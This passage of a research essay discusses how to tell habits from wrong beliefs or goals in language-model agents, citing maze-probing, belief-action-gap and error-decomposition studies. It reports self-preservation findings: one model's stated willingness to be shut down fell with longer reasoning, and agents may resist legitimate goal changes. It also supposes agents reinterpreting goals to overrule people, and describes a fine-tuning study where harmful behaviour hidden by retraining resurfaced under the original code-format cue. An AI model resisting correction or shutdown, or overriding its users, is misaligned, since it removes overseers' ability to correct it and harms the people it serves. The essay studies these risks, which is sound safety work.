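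For two of the targets, the copies with control started behind their twins but overtook them. An operator who looked only at two agents' current answers could therefore misjudge which would take more training to correct. The effect may differ in large models, and here both groups reached about the same level after 16 training updates.

### Reading beliefs from the network

Researchers can also look for an agent's beliefs in its internal activity instead of relying on its own reports. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. They trained a separate small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity, then checked whether each move made sense in the reconstructed maze.

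About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a poor internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches may be coincidences, though, because the reconstructions were blurry and there were only four possible moves. In the mazes with the most walls, 37% of the wrong moves were right in the reconstruction.

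Arghal and colleagues also put a useless key in some mazes. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though there was no door to unlock, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model learned in training that keys usually mean progress in a game. The agent might value keys, or seeing a key might trigger it to approach. Blocking the direct route to the key would be a useful next test.

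Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used the same model to separate mistaken beliefs from a failure to act on beliefs. They inferred how much the agent valued each situation from its choices, then calculated

belief-action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

using the beliefs they had decoded from its activity. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that the key is on the left and 20% confident that it is on the right, and reaching the key is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2. If the agent goes right, the gap is 0.6. If it goes left, the gap is 0, even if the key turns out to be on the right.

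A habit should produce a large gap and a wrong goal a small one, but only if researchers infer the agent's values from choices that the habit hasn't affected. If an agent always presses left out of habit, researchers may conclude that it values whatever the left key earns. To avoid this, they would have to infer values in one setting and test them in another, where the cue for the habit is absent.

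Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the agent's position was harder to decode afterwards. This suggests that reasoning helped the agent act on what it knew without giving it a clearer picture of the maze. But the size of the change is uncertain, because after reasoning the inferred values predicted only 45% of the agent's moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing.

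### When there is no habit pathway to silence

Reading a belief from a network was much easier than changing a choice by editing the network. When Okcu and colleagues altered activity near the end of the agent's reasoning to push it towards a particular move, they succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random edit. Replacing all the activity they were targeting worked 21% of the time. Arghal and colleagues could change the agent's choices only by editing every layer at once.

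If a language model has no distinct cue-to-response pathway, researchers have nothing specific to silence, and an edit large enough to stop a habit might also damage planning. If the agent kept pressing left after they tried to silence the pathway, it might still be pursuing gold, or they might have missed the pathway. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have components that can be separated this way. Without silencing, their design depends on behaviour that other language models failed to predict.

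Editing the text worked much better. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched in every case where its preference for its first choice had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95%. If a habit exists only in the context, researchers may therefore be able to suppress it by removing the record of past actions.

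It makes sense to study agents whose habits are easy to find before looking for habits in a model's weights. Bao and colleagues' virtual people store each habit's strength as a number, so a researcher could set that number to zero and see what changes. This would also show whether the knowledge and blocked-route tests give the right diagnosis when the answer is known.

### Matching the correction to the cause

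Before correcting an agent, its operator should run the same task several times to see whether it fails consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent should put 0% of its money into old stocks. If it puts in 40% in each of four runs, its mean squared error is 1,600, all of it from bias. If it puts in 0% in three runs and 80% in the fourth, its mean squared error is again 1,600, but its average is 20%, so the squared bias is 400 and the variance is 1,200. The second agent mostly needs to become more reliable. The first might have a habit or a wrong goal, since either can produce the same error every time.

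Each cause of a consistent error predicts a different correction:

| Cause | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Strong habit | New experience, with reward for a different response to the old cue | Explaining what the agent already knows |
| Poor model of consequences | Accurate information about what each action now leads to | More reasoning from the same wrong information |
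| Good knowledge that the agent does not use | More deliberation before acting | More information |
| Still values the old outcome | Changing the goal, through training or clearer instructions | Better planning |

An operator can help tell a habit from a wrong goal by trying a different correction on each of several identical copies of the agent, giving one accurate information, another more time to reason, and a third new training. Success with information or extra reasoning would be more informative than success with training, because training could change a habit and a goal at the same time.

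New experience may also hide an old behaviour without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation almost eliminated those answers. But they were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for a code format, as in the original training, though still only 0.41% of answers.

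The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were harmful, compared with 22% when the prompt had the code format. These models had learned something broader than a habit, but the result is a good reason to test any correction with the old cues present.

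Deliberation reduced the belief-action gap in the maze, but *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning slightly increased the average distance between models' stated values and their responses, from 0.169 to 0.179. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) also distinguishes wrong values from a failure to act on the right ones, and proposes that longer reasoning helps, but with diminishing returns.

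### When more deliberation makes things worse

Deliberation could also change an agent's goal. An agent on a long task has to keep checking whether its current step still serves the task's purpose. The same kind of checking could lead it to ask what its instructions are for, or how they would apply in situations unlike any in its training. Its developers specified its goals partly through examples, which can be interpreted in more than one way, so an agent that had always seemed helpful might conclude that helping people means overruling them.

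An agent that wants to complete a task gains nothing by swapping it for another, but it may reinterpret the task and think it is pursuing the same goal more accurately. Reward training penalises agents that abandon their tasks, though it gives little protection against interpretations that never came up during training.

So far, the effect of longer reasoning seems to depend on the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning, while OpenAI o3's share of safe answers rose from 72% to 76%. These were answers to safety questions, so they don't show that either model would resist a shutdown.

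Hägele and colleagues found that when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. Telling models to reason more reduced that share slightly in most of them, so the amount of reasoning may not be the cause. The researchers expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks had a known correct answer, and none gave an agent a reason to reconsider its goal over a long period. The researchers also warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train capable models on the wrong objective.

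Making an agent resistant to drift can also make it resist legitimate corrections, because an agent that has worked out which goals matter most to it has a reason to protect them from later changes. This is not inevitable, since some models resisted emails arguing for another goal but still switched when their instructions changed. A test of resistance to drift also needs a case in which the agent's owner changes the goal, because an agent that ignored everyone would get a perfect score if the test included only unwanted pressure.
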